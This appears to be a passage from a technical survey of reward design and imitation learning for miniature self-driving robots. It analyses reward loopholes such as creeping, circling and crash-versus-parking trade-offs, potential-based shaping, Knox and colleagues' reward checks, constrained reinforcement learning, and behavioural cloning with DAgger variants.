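Wiggers and Visser blame the reward, which does not distinguish a car that corrects its course erratically from one that corrects it carefully. The cosine is almost flat around zero, which supports this explanation. A car that points 10 degrees away from the lane direction loses only 1.5 per cent of the alignment reward, and one that points 20 degrees away loses 6 per cent. The distance term penalizes wide swings, but small, quick ones barely reduce the reward. The timing of the commands may also have contributed. Each steering command lasted eight frames,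 about a quarter of a second, and driving at higher speeds improved when Wiggers and Visser halved this interval in testing.

The obvious way to discourage zig-zagging is to penalise excessive steering, as one of AWS's sample reward functions for DeepRacer does. Another AWS sample gives a full point whenever the car is on the track and at least 5 centimetres from its edge. That reward alone does not depend on weaving or speed, so even a car parked within those limits receives the full point.

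A steering penalty has to be small. Freedberg and colleagues subtracted 100 |v_L − v_R| per step, where v_L and v_R are the commands to the left and right wheels, each between −1 and 1. A new agent trained for 80,000 steps on the long straight road made no progress and appeared to be trying to leave the track. They suspect that the penalty kept the robot from aligning itself before driving on. The size of the penalty may also explain the result. Two random numbers between −1 and 1 differ by two thirds on average, so an untrained policy lost about 67 points per step. After 15 steps it had lost about 1,000 points, the same as the penalty for leaving the road, and leaving the road also stopped the losses.

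MetaUrban, a simulator of city spaces, penalises sharp steering only at higher speeds. According to its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the penalty applies only to steering beyond a limit of 1 divided by the vehicle's speed. At speed 4, the vehicle can use a quarter of its steering range without penalty, and at speed 1 or below it can use all of it.

Rewards for progress also have loopholes. *Teaching a Virtual Duckietown Agent to Stop* (Aflaki, 2021) trained a simulated Duckiebot to halt at a stop sign. The policy controlled only the throttle and received +1 for every step that brought the robot closer to the ideal stopping place and −1 for every step that took it further away. Many of the resulting policies slowed to a crawl near the sign and never quite stopped, because crawling earned more reward. A robot that reaches the sign in 100 steps and then stops earns 100 points,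 but one that spreads the same distance over all 500 steps of the episode earns 500.

Aflaki responded by resetting the simulator whenever the robot's speed fell below a threshold. The policies then stopped too early more often, because halting anywhere ended the episode. Aflaki tried thresholds between 0.0055 and 0.2 metres per second, and the lowest gave the best compromise. Rewarding the distance covered instead of the number of steps would have removed the incentive to creep, because the robot would have earned the same total for approaching the sign at any speed.

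MetaUrban measures progress as the change in the vehicle's position along its route, and one of Kalapos and colleagues' two Duckietown rewards likewise increases with distance along the right lane. A vehicle that circles on the spot gains nothing from either. Other rewards can encourage circling. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that learned to go around in circles collecting points and did not finish the course. OpenAI suggests adding human demonstrations or a small amount of human feedback on whole drives. Duckietown's competition scoring also excludes circling, according to Duckietown's *Challenge "aido2_LF_r2-v4"*.

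Kalapos and colleagues' other reward is the sum of two parts, one for facing the right way and one for the speed of the faster wheel. The right way depends on the robot's position, so a robot to the left of the lane centre should point slightly to the right. The robot still receives some reward when its heading is off by up to 50 degrees. Policies that could control each wheel freely did not learn to drive fast with this reward, while those rewarded for distance did better, probably because a stationary robot gets the full orientation reward if it faces the right way. The problem disappeared when Kalapos and colleagues changed the commands so that zero meant full speed and the policy only decided how much to brake.

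### When leaving the road scores better than standing still

Some designers punish stopping directly. The reward that Yao and colleagues used in their 2026 Duckietown experiments contains a term against each of three unwanted behaviours: stopping, pointing too far away from the lane direction, and driving along the lane's edge. With s as the robot's speed on a scale from 0 to 1, θ as its heading error and e as its sideways distance from the lane's reference line, the reward for one step is

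r = 1.5 s · max(cos θ, 0) + 0.02 · min(1, s/0.1) − 3 · max(0, 1 − s/0.1)² − 0.2 · max(0, |θ| − 30°) − 4 · max(0, |e| − 0.1)

If the simulator cannot assign the robot to a valid position in a lane, the formula does not apply and the reward is −5.

A robot that drives along the lane at full speed earns 1.52 points per step, 1.5 for progress and 0.02 for moving. One that stands still in the same place gets −3, entirely from the third term. This penalty shrinks quickly with speed, so the total is about −0.67 at 5 per cent of full speed and positive from about 8 per cent. The incentive to speed up is therefore strongest when the robot is almost stationary.

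The robot loses 6 points for standing still for two steps, more than the 5 it loses for an invalid position. If leaving the road ends the episode, the robot can lose fewer points by leaving than by standing still, since it loses 5 points once instead of 300 over 100 steps. If the episode continues, the robot loses 5 points for every step off the road, so it loses fewer points by standing still. Yao and colleagues ended their test runs when the robot left the lane or hit something, but they do not state the rule for training in their paper. Gym-duckietown's standard rule ends the episode when the robot strays too far from the road. In MetaUrban, the agent loses 5 points for leaving the route, and the episode ends at once.

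A policy that can follow the lane earns far more by driving than by choosing either option. The order of the two matters when driving on is impossible or the policy has not yet learned how. If an obstacle blocked the whole lane, the safe response would be to stop and wait, but this reward penalizes that response. Yao and colleagues trained with obstacles in random places, yet their formula has no separate term for hitting one. Their policies could learn to drive around obstacles, but the reward provided no incentive to learn to wait.

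The formula gives the heading term a free zone of 30 degrees, but the paper does not state whether the excess is measured in degrees or radians, and the unit greatly changes how circling scores. For a robot that circles at half speed with one wheel stopped, the terms for progress and motion average 0.26 points per step over a full circle. If the excess is in radians, the heading penalty averages 0.22, so circling roughly breaks even and scores much better than standing still. If it is in degrees, the penalty averages 12.5 and circling scores worse than any other behaviour.

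The edge term lets the robot drive anywhere within 0.1 of the reference line. Yao and colleagues' final policy had a mean deviation of between 0.07 and 0.08 on three simulated maps, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for an ordinary policy trained on the same reward. The comparison is fair only on the first map, where both policies drove about equally far. The shared reward allowed the wider deviation but cannot explain why only one policy deviated that much.

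*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022), which used a simulator of full-size cars, warns of the opposite mistake. An excessive penalty for straying more than two metres from the lane centre tends to make the car wait for the episode to run out, so the researchers limited that penalty. They also subtracted 0.1 points at every step to keep the car moving. The car lost 200 points for a collision, as much as for 2,000 steps of waiting, so it had far less incentive than Yao and colleagues' robot to crash rather than stand still. However, it also gained one point per step for every metre per second of speed, so at the desired 8 metres per second it could make up for a collision in about 25 steps.

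Highway-env, a simulator of motorway driving, does not allow negative rewards. The Farama Foundation, which maintains it, explains that an agent with no good way to drive might otherwise prefer to end the episode early by causing a collision. Its documentation also justifies keeping rewards between 0 and 1 by noting that adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy. This is true only when all drives last equally long. Suppose one car drives badly for 100 steps at −0.2 points each, for a return of −20. Another crashes after 10 such steps and loses 5 points for the crash, for a return of −7, so it scores higher. If the designer adds 1 point to every step, the returns become 80 and 3, and the car that did not crash scores higher.

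Constants that look harmless can therefore change what a policy learns. Wiggers and Visser subtracted 0.1 per step to encourage action, but their car could not stand still, so the constant only made each further step of driving worth less. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues mention rescaling Duckietown's rewards to between 0 and 1 simply because their training code handles large values poorly. If rewards are positive, however, a policy can collect them by making the episode last as long as possible without getting anywhere, like the parked car in AWS's example.

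### Shaping without changing the best policy

Most of the terms above reward behavior that usually leads to a successful drive, such as facing along the lane, rather than success itself. Adding such terms to the task reward is called reward shaping. It can greatly speed up learning, because a policy that crashes within seconds would otherwise get almost no information about how to improve. But the best policy for the combined reward may differ from the best policy for the task.

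In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping avoids this danger. The designer assigns each state s of the car and its surroundings a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, a number up to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ = 1, the extra reward equals the change in potential.

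Suppose a robot drives around three places, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 5 and 10. It earns 5 points for going from A to B and 5 for going from B to C, then loses 10 for returning to A, so each lap earns a total of zero. If the designer rewarded the increases but didn't penalize the decrease, each lap would earn 10 points, and driving in circles could become the best policy.

The same cancellation happens over a whole drive. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the first and the last:

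F₁ + F₂ + … + F_T = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). This total is the same for all drives from the same starting point, so the shaping cannot make a worse drive look better. If the potential were not set to zero at the end, a robot that crashed in a place with a high potential would keep the bonus.

To teach their robot to stay back from a slower vehicle, Kalapos and colleagues used the simulator's proximity penalty, which grows as two vehicles come too close. The robot earned points whenever this penalty decreased but lost none when it increased, so in principle it could have earned unlimited points by repeatedly closing up and dropping back. Deducting points when the penalty increased would have closed this loophole and still guided the robot. Kalapos and colleagues report no such behaviour, and in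 the drive they show, the robot settled at a short but safe distance. Over 15 simulated drives of up to 60 seconds, policies trained with the proximity term lasted 52 seconds on average, compared with 46 seconds for policies rewarded only for distance. The rewards also differed in other ways, so the proximity term may not explain the improvement.

A reward term meant only as shaping can still change which policy is optimal. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) trains a policy to choose how far ahead on the track a car should aim. Its reward includes speed, progress, penalties for collisions and stalling, and a penalty for deviating from a rule-of-thumb aiming distance. The paper describes this last penalty as a shaping signal that stabilises training, and the finished policy does not use the rule. But the penalty is not a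 difference between potentials, so it falls outside Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The policy is penalised for departing from the rule even when a different distance would work better. The paper also clips every reward to between −20 and 50, which steadies training but means that the reward for a collision cannot fall below −20, whatever penalty the designer chooses.

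### Eight checks for a driving reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how common these faults are. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten in detail, mostly by corresponding with the researchers. They also developed eight checks for reward designers, who can apply them mostly without training anything. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, but failing one of the last four is only a warning. The examples in the table apply the checks to the rewards described above.

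| Check | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | points for a way of driving instead of its outcome, without a guarantee | bonus for facing along the lane |
| Order of preference | a clearly worse drive has the higher return | leaving the road beats waiting |
| Tolerance of risk | driving pays off despite an unacceptable crash rate | 25 steps of driving pay for a collision |
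| Learnable loophole | the reward encourages a fault seen in trained policies | creeping towards a stop sign |
| Missing attribute | an outcome that matters has no effect on the return | Yao and colleagues have no term for hitting an obstacle |
| Redundant attribute | two terms measure the same outcome | separate penalties for distance from the lane centre and for exceeding two metres |
| Trial-and-error design | the designer adjusts the reward until one algorithm drives well | Aflaki adjusts the speed threshold after each model |
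| Incomplete description | the reward, discount, time step or rule for ending episodes is missing | no stated rule for ending training episodes |

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. Eight of the 13 were among the ten they studied closely. None of these eight separated the shaping from the reward for the task or discussed whether it changed the best policy. Only one discussed its harmful effects, reporting that cars in a racing game failed to take the fastest line partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

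Knox and colleagues advise designers to reward outcomes and not the means of achieving them. Keeping to the middle of the lane, for example, has no value in itself, and a policy that is very good at earning points for it may sacrifice outcomes that matter, such as by refusing to move aside for a pedestrian. Fuel costs are a real part of the outcome. Penalizing them can also conflict with avoiding a crash, because it discourages accelerating even when that would prevent a collision, but with the right weights the better overall outcome still earns more reward.

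Knox and colleagues tested whether the rewards rank outcomes as people would by comparing a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Anyone responsible for the car would prefer it to stay parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The other two got the order right, but that does not show how much risk they tolerated. Knox and colleagues therefore added a third drive, a successful one, and asked how likely success would have to be for driving and staying parked to score the same. With p as the probability of success and G as the return,

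G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Take a 10-kilometre trip that earns 10 points per kilometre, and a crash that costs 1,000 points. A successful trip returns 100 points, staying parked returns 0, and a crash halfway returns 50 − 1,000 = −950. Solving the equation gives p = 950/1,050, or about 90 per cent. There are then p/(1 − p) = 9.5 successful trips for each crash, and the crash itself comes after half a trip:

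distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of trip = (9.5 + 0.5) × 10 km = 100 km

A policy that crashes once every 100 kilometres would score the same as a parked car, and a slightly safer one would score higher. When staying parked scores zero, this break-even distance is the crash penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. To set it at one million kilometres, designers must make the crash penalty a million times the reward per kilometre.

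The rule sets a very low standard when applied to Duckietown's default reward. A robot driving along the centre line at v metres per second earns v points per step. At 30 steps per second, it covers v/30 metres per step, so it earns 30 points per metre at any speed. Leaving the road loses the robot 1,000 points, which it earns back in 1,000/30, or about 33, metres. A robot that leaves the road every 40 metres therefore scores better than one that stays parked. That may be acceptable for a toy car in a laboratory, but not if someone copies the reward into a project with larger vehicles.

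Knox and colleagues compared their nine rewards with the accident rates of American drivers. They estimated the rate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would have been acceptable. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but an error of two or three times would not close a gap this large. One of the nine rewards was meant for the racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that it should not have to meet the standards of public roads. They also added up rewards without discounting later ones, although nearly all of the publications discounted them in training.

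The review found few obvious loopholes, such as driving in circles to earn reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers had noticed such loopholes and adjusted the reward until they disappeared. All eight research groups that described their design process had worked by trial and error. A reward adjusted this way may suit only the algorithm and training time the designers tested it with, and it favours that algorithm in comparisons with others. Knox and colleagues consider such adjustment legitimate for shaping, which is part of the learning method, or when watching the car drive has taught the designers something about what they want. Only one of the ten publications fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rule for ending episodes.

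### Crash penalties and separate safety costs

Designers set crash penalties low so that the agent keeps driving while it learns. A beginner crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is very high, the agent correctly learns not to drive and gathers no experience from which to improve. Under the break-even rule, a policy that earns 30 points per metre and crashes every 10 metres earns 300 points between crashes, so any penalty above 300 makes parking the better choice. Once the policy crashes only every 100 metres, that threshold rises to 3,000.

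Knox and colleagues agree that this can happen but reject a permanently low penalty as the solution, because the penalty that works best for learning depends on how well the policy currently drives, and the reward for the task should not depend on the driver. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Because the low penalty is temporary, it does not affect which policy is best in the end. They also propose measuring every part of the reward in money, so that the price of a crash relative to a kilometre has a meaning outside the simulator.

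Ending the episode when the car crashes is a penalty, because the car loses any reward it could still have earned. Kalapos and colleagues used no other penalty for collisions. For a good driver, the penalty shrinks during the drive, from almost the whole return in the first second to almost nothing in the last. A poor driver that would otherwise have kept losing points gains from crashing.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) train simulated cars by having them drive among one another, and draw each reward weight at random from a range instead of fixing it. Hitting another vehicle subtracts C (1 + 0.1 v) points, where v is the speed in metres per second and C lies between 0 and 1. For a given C, the penalty is therefore twice as large at 10 metres per second as at a standstill. If C is at least 0.5, the collision also ends the drive, so a tiny difference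 in C near that threshold can make a large difference to the return. The reward for lane position varies as well, with a preferred line up to 30 centimetres to either side of the centre. Training across many weights makes the result less dependent on one designer's guess, but someone still has to choose the ranges.

Another approach keeps safety out of the reward. MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the documentation of another driving simulator, describes a cost that the simulator reports separately from the reward at each step. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on this cost, and training looks for the policy with the highest return that respects it:

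maximise the average of Σ rₜ, subject to the average of Σ cₜ ≤ L

Here cₜ is the cost at step t and L is the limit on total cost for one drive. In lane following, cₜ could be 1 for each step outside the lane and 0 otherwise, with a limit of five steps per drive. The designer then decides how many steps outside the lane are acceptable, instead of how many points each one is worth.

A common training method finds the price automatically. It trains the policy on the reward r − λc, where λ is the current price of one unit of cost, and regularly updates this price:

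λ ← max(0, λ + η (average cost − L))

η sets the size of each adjustment to the penalty for a step outside the lane. If the car spends 25 steps per drive outside the lane and the limit is 5, an η of 0.01 raises the penalty by 0.2. The penalty keeps rising until the policy meets the limit, and falls if the policy becomes more careful than necessary. This resembles Knox and colleagues' gradually increasing penalty, except that the increase depends on the car's measured driving. However, if the penalty rises faster than the policy improves, the car can again learn to stay parked, because a parked car also meets the limit.

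A limit on the average cost also permits very uneven results. A car that spends five steps outside the lane on every drive has the same average cost as one that drives perfectly 99 times and then spends 500 steps off the road on the hundredth drive. On a miniature track, someone has to put the second car back, but the same failure on a public road could kill someone. To rule it out, a designer has to limit the cost of the worst drives as well as the average.

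## Learning to drive by copying demonstrations, and how it fails

Imitation learning needs no reward because the demonstrations define good driving. However, training in behavioural cloning ignores where the predicted commands would take the car, which causes most of the method's failures.

### The cloning loss and a small steering error

Training usually minimises the mean squared error between predicted and recorded actions. A policy with two outputs needs a weight for each error. Couto and colleagues minimised

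L(π) = (1/N) Σ [(ŝᵢ − sᵢ)² + w (v̂ᵢ − vᵢ)²]

where sᵢ and vᵢ are the recorded steering and speed for the i-th of N images, and the hats mark the policy's predictions. They set the weight w for speed to at most 0.25, because staying on the route depends mainly on steering.

Minimizing squared error causes trouble at intersections because the same image may come before a left turn on one lap and before driving straight on the next. The prediction with the smallest squared error lies between the two. Couto and colleagues therefore also gave their policy a command to follow the lane, turn left or turn right, which a person selected during the drive.

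Suppose a car drives at 1 metre per second, takes 30 images per second, and learned from a driver who never strayed more than 5 centimetres from the middle of the lane. A slightly wrong command leaves the car pointing 3 degrees to the right. It moves 1.7 millimetres sideways between images and is 5.2 centimetres off after one second. The camera now takes images from a position the driver never occupied, where the training loss never measured the policy's output. The network may still steer back, or it may keep the wheels almost straight, since that was correct for most of its training images. In the second case, each new image resembles the training data less than the one before. This shift in the images is called covariate shift, and the car's growing deviation is called compounding error.

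A simple model shows what the loss fails to measure. Let e be the car's sideways deviation and let each step add a new error η of 1 millimetre:

eₜ₊₁ = k eₜ + η

The factor k describes how the policy reacts to being off the line. If it removes 5 per cent of the deviation per step (k = 0.95), the deviation levels off at η/(1 − k), or 2 centimetres, where η is the error added at each step. If it doesn't react at all (k = 1), the car is 20 centimetres off after 200 steps. If its reaction increases the deviation by 5 per cent per step (k = 1.05), the deviation passes 26 centimetres, the margin on Stocco and colleagues' track, at step 55. The cloning loss measures η, but it is a poor measure of k unless the data include images from beside the line, and a very good driver provides few of those.

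### How fast errors can add up

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved an upper bound on how much worse a policy can perform than the driver it copies. Suppose each of the T steps in a drive receives a penalty between 0 and 1, such as 1 for each step off the road. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy and the driver choose different actions at step t, measured on the driver's own drives, and let ε be the average of εₜ over all T steps.

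Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the driver would have done, so it has met the same situations. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After that, the demonstrations guarantee nothing, and in the worst case every remaining step costs 1. There are at most T of them. If J is the average total cost of a drive and π* is the driver, then

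J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Σ εₜ T = J(π*) + T²ε

The cost grows only linearly under two other conditions, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out. The error rate ε must hold on the policy's own drives, and a single mistake must add at most u to the remaining cost if the driver takes over straight afterwards. Imagine a drive that the policy begins and the driver finishes. Moving the handover one step later adds at most u times the probability of a mistake at that step. It takes T such moves to give the policy the whole drive, so

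J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

A drive of 200 steps lasts ten seconds at 20 images per second. With an error rate of 0.001, T²ε is 40 and Tε is 0.2. Doubling the length of the drive raises them to 160 and 0.4. The two numbers do not describe the same policy, because a policy with an error rate of 0.001 on the driver's images can have a much higher error rate on images from its own driving.

The figure of 40 is also pessimistic, because a policy reaches it only if all its mistakes fall on the first step and it never recovers. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the worst case is about 19, and 82 per cent of drives contain no mistake. The assumption that the policy never recovers is realistic for a model car that has left the track, since it stays off until someone picks it up, but not for one that has drifted 2 centimetres and can steer back.

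The proof also counts any difference from the driver's action as a mistake. That makes sense for a choice between left, right and straight on, but a predicted steering angle almost never matches the recorded one exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

### When plain cloning is enough

For many years the quadratic bound was the standard argument for asking the driver for more help during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can do better. They count whole drives instead of steps, measuring the share on which the policy departs from the driver at least once. This share is the same whether the policy or the driver is in control, because the two drives are identical up to the first departure. A drive with a departure adds at most T to the total loss.

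The policy has to be trained with the logarithmic loss, −log π(aᵢ | oᵢ), which is large when the policy gave the recorded action aᵢ a low probability for the observation oᵢ. With n demonstrated drives and a choice among |Π| possible policies, the following then holds with probability 1 − δ:

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 8T log(2|Π|/δ) / n

For a fixed number of demonstrations, the gap between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's grows only linearly with the length of the drive. This doesn't contradict the older bound, which is based on the error rate per step rather than the number of demonstrations.

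The result requires the network to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all driving networks do, and to be able to represent the driver's behaviour exactly. The second condition may fail in a testbed, because an imitation gap can arise when the driver has information that the camera images lack. If the best available policy still errs at some rate per step, the T² term can return. Foster and colleagues ruled this out in their experiments by giving the imitator the same network architecture as the expert. In a simple racing game with obstacles, the added cost rose only slightly as the drives became longer.

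The driver must also be consistent. Foster and colleagues proved that if the driver reacts differently to the same situation from one lap to the next, as people do, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with the square of the drive length.

Steering angles are harder to copy because they are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that the favourable results require a match with the driver that is unattainable for continuous actions. They construct problems that look easy, in which the driver's behaviour is smooth and deterministic and disturbances die out quickly by themselves. Even so, for any smooth, deterministic policy learned from the demonstrations alone, the error while driving can exceed the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the drive.

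The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The demonstrations are too few to show which system the learner is facing, and the corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. In a simulated version, policies that sent random commands or none ended up closer to the target than every learned policy. Among the learned policies, cloning with squared error did badly, and a diffusion policy, which produces an action by removing noise from a random starting value in many small steps, did better. The diffusion policy improved further with action chunking, in which it carried out four or eight actions in a row without taking in new observations.

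Chunking is less attractive for a car. In the constructed problems, errors fade even while the policy acts without new observations, but a car that has drifted does not return to its lane by itself. Executing eight commands at 10 per second means driving for 0.8 seconds without new observations, or 1.1 metres at the 1.4 metres per second of Stocco and colleagues' Donkey Car. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) pairs chunking with collecting more varied data, which suits cars better. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids the exponential growth in error if the expert corrects disturbances and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the intended path.

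These results all concern worst cases, and none of them shows that following a lane on a printed mat is one. Stocco and colleagues' cloned networks drove 50 laps each without leaving the track. The theory does explain why a network with an equally small training error might fail if its training data lacks off-centre images.

### Recovery demonstrations and noise injection

The simplest way to get such images is to demonstrate recoveries. The driver places the car near the edge or at an angle to the lane, starts recording, and steers back. The recording must not include the drive out to the edge, or the policy will learn to drive there. This method requires little besides the driver's time, but it covers only the mistakes that the driver thinks of.

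Noise injection produces mistakes automatically. A program adds a disturbance to the driver's command before it reaches the motors, the car veers off, and the driver steers it back. The training data include the driver's command but not the disturbance. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) tested the method on a remote-controlled truck with two hours of demonstrations from a residential area. The complete system needed 0.67 interventions on average, while a model trained without the noisy data needed 8.67 and missed 24.4 per cent of its turns.

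The disturbance should be large enough to noticeably widen the range of images, but not so large that it risks throwing a fast car off the track before the driver reacts. In a simulator, leaving the track does no damage, and a scripted driver can keep making corrections indefinitely.

### DAgger

Recoveries and noise are guesses about which mistakes the policy will make. Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced together with the linear bound, lets the policy make them and asks the driver what it should have done:

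1. Let the driver drive, and store each observation with the driver's action.
2. Train a policy on all the stored pairs.
3. Let this policy drive, and store the observations it meets.
4. Ask the driver for the right action for each of these observations, and add the new pairs to the old ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a chosen number of rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

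In step 3, the driver can share control with the policy. At each time step, the car takes the driver's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise, and β shrinks each round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the data with situations a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person demonstrated the steering, and a simple linear policy chose a steering command five times per second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were so similar. After 5 rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching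 them, so the data did not show how to get unstuck.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, DAgger guarantees the linear bound plus a constant. Here ε is the lowest average error any single policy of the chosen type could reach on all the collected data, so a network too small to learn the corrections doesn't benefit from them. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with a single minimum that training can find. Deep networks don't satisfy this assumption.

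### Letting the driver take over

On a physical car, DAgger lets a half-trained policy drive during data collection, so the car crashes. The human driver also has to give commands that the car does not follow. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds. When control switches between the driver and the policy, the steering seems to lag, so the driver turns the wheel further and the data contain exaggerated corrections. A program that computes the right action from the car's position does not have this problem, which is one reason researchers often run DAgger in simulation.

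Several variants of DAgger limit when the driving policy may control the car. SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), adds a learned safety policy that hands control to the reference driver when it classifies the situation as unsafe. This avoids crashes and reduces the number of queries to the reference driver, but if the safety policy misses a danger, the driving policy stays in control. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) train several networks and let them act only when their outputs agree closely, because the networks are expected to disagree in unfamiliar situations. The designer has to choose how much disagreement to allow.

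In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the policy drive, takes over when the car gets into danger, steers it back to safety and returns control. Only the person's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data. The person has full control during a recovery, so the steering feels normal.

Kelly and colleagues tested this with a full-size car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. The policies received distances and speeds, not images. Each method started with 10,000 examples of ordinary driving and collected as many as 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Over about a kilometre of test driving per method, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Because the distances were short, Kelly and colleagues treat these results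 as a reason for further tests, not as proof. In simulation, where they could drive more, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. DAgger's results became unstable in later rounds, as the policy gained more control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag made the person steer worse.

HG-DAgger depends on a person noticing danger in time. A miniature car leaves that person little time to react, even at low speed. At 1.4 metres per second, a car pointing 20 degrees away from the lane direction moves 24 centimetres sideways in half a second, which is nearly the distance from the centre of a 52-centimetre-wide track to its edge.

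Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Imitation Learning-based Control Policies for Autonomous Racing*, avoided the problem by training in simulation, for safety, with a program in the person's place. Their 1:10 F1TENTH car steered by laser scans. The program knew the car's exact position and took over whenever its own speed or steering differed from the policy's by more than a set amount. Each method used 20,000 labelled examples. They then drove the physical car at 3 metres per second:

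| Method | Distance on the physical track | Distance after further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 6.44 m | 6.44 m |
| DAgger | 8.49 m | 6.29 m |
| HG-DAgger | 37.74 m | 64.08 m, with a complete lap |
| Expert intervention learning | 38.04 m | 39.50 m |

Expert intervention learning extends HG-DAgger by also treating the absence of a takeover as a sign that the policy was driving acceptably. The policies from the two methods with takeovers drove more than four times as far as the others, but neither completed a lap without reinforcement learning. A policy trained from scratch with reinforcement learning drove only 5.27 metres. The table has one distance for each policy, so small differences mean little. The program that took over reacted instantly and had no lapses in attention, so takeovers by a person might help less.

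### The winner of the 2019 AI Driving Olympics

Combining sources can also make training data more varied. Sazanovich, Chaika and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning Approach for AI Driving Olympics*, describe the policy that won the 2019 Duckietown lane-following contest. They trained it on equal shares of four kinds of recordings: real drives uploaded by Duckietown users, real drives from their own laboratory, simulated drives on a simple loop, and simulated drives on a map with intersections. In the laboratory and the simulator, a program drove the robot, steering in proportion to its distance from the lane centre and how fast that distance changed. They varied the lighting and the objects around the track. They also kept drives in which the robot strayed slightly out of its lane, because these show how to return.

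The training set was small, at 20,294 images, and the network was also small because it had to run on a single processor. It received one image of 64 by 32 pixels and predicted the commands for the two wheels. Adding earlier frames did not help. The table compares this network with versions trained on only the real or only the simulated data, and with Duckietown's conventional lane-following program. Distances are in road tiles of about 60 centimetres, summed over three starting points in the first two tests and two in the final.

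| Driver | Error on laboratory images | Error on uploaded images | Tiles in simulator | Tiles on real test track | Tiles in final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on mixed data | 0.0178 | 0.0070 | 9.71 | 19.28 | 30 |
| Trained on real data | 0.0168 | 0.0064 | 8.84 | 15.75 | 9 |
| Trained on simulated data | 0.1325 | 0.4285 | 11.51 | 2.48 | not tested |
| Conventional program | – | – | 6.83 | 11.36 | 10 |

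The policy trained only in simulation drove farthest in the simulator but failed almost immediately on the real track. More surprisingly, adding simulated images to the real ones in training improved driving on the real track. In the final, the policy trained on this mix gained most of its lead from one of the two starting points, where it covered 19 tiles and the other policies covered 1 and 2. From the second starting point, it covered 11 tiles and the others covered 8 each. Two starts are too few to estimate the size of the advantage, but the mixed policy also drove farthest on the test track, which was not used to choose the winner.

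### Cloning, DAgger and adversarial imitation in Duckietown

In *Imitation Learning for Generalizable Self-Driving Policy with Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Lőrincz, Szemenyei and Moni (2022) took all their demonstrations from a program driving a simulated robot. The program used the robot's exact position to steer towards a point further along the lane. The researchers compared three ways of imitating the program from images of 80 by 60 pixels. One of them, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the program's, and rewards the policy for being hard to distinguish.

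Cloning and DAgger both lasted the full 15 seconds in the simulator and covered 5.44 and 5.67 tiles, as medians of five drives. The cloned policy spent 0.63 seconds outside the permitted area and DAgger none. GAIL covered 4.78 tiles in 13.55 seconds, which Lőrincz and colleagues attribute to poorly chosen training settings. DAgger's small lead over cloning may also reflect its larger training set. It trained on 98,304 examples from the driver, the same number as cloning, plus 65,536 from its own drives with the driver's corrections, for a total of 163,840.

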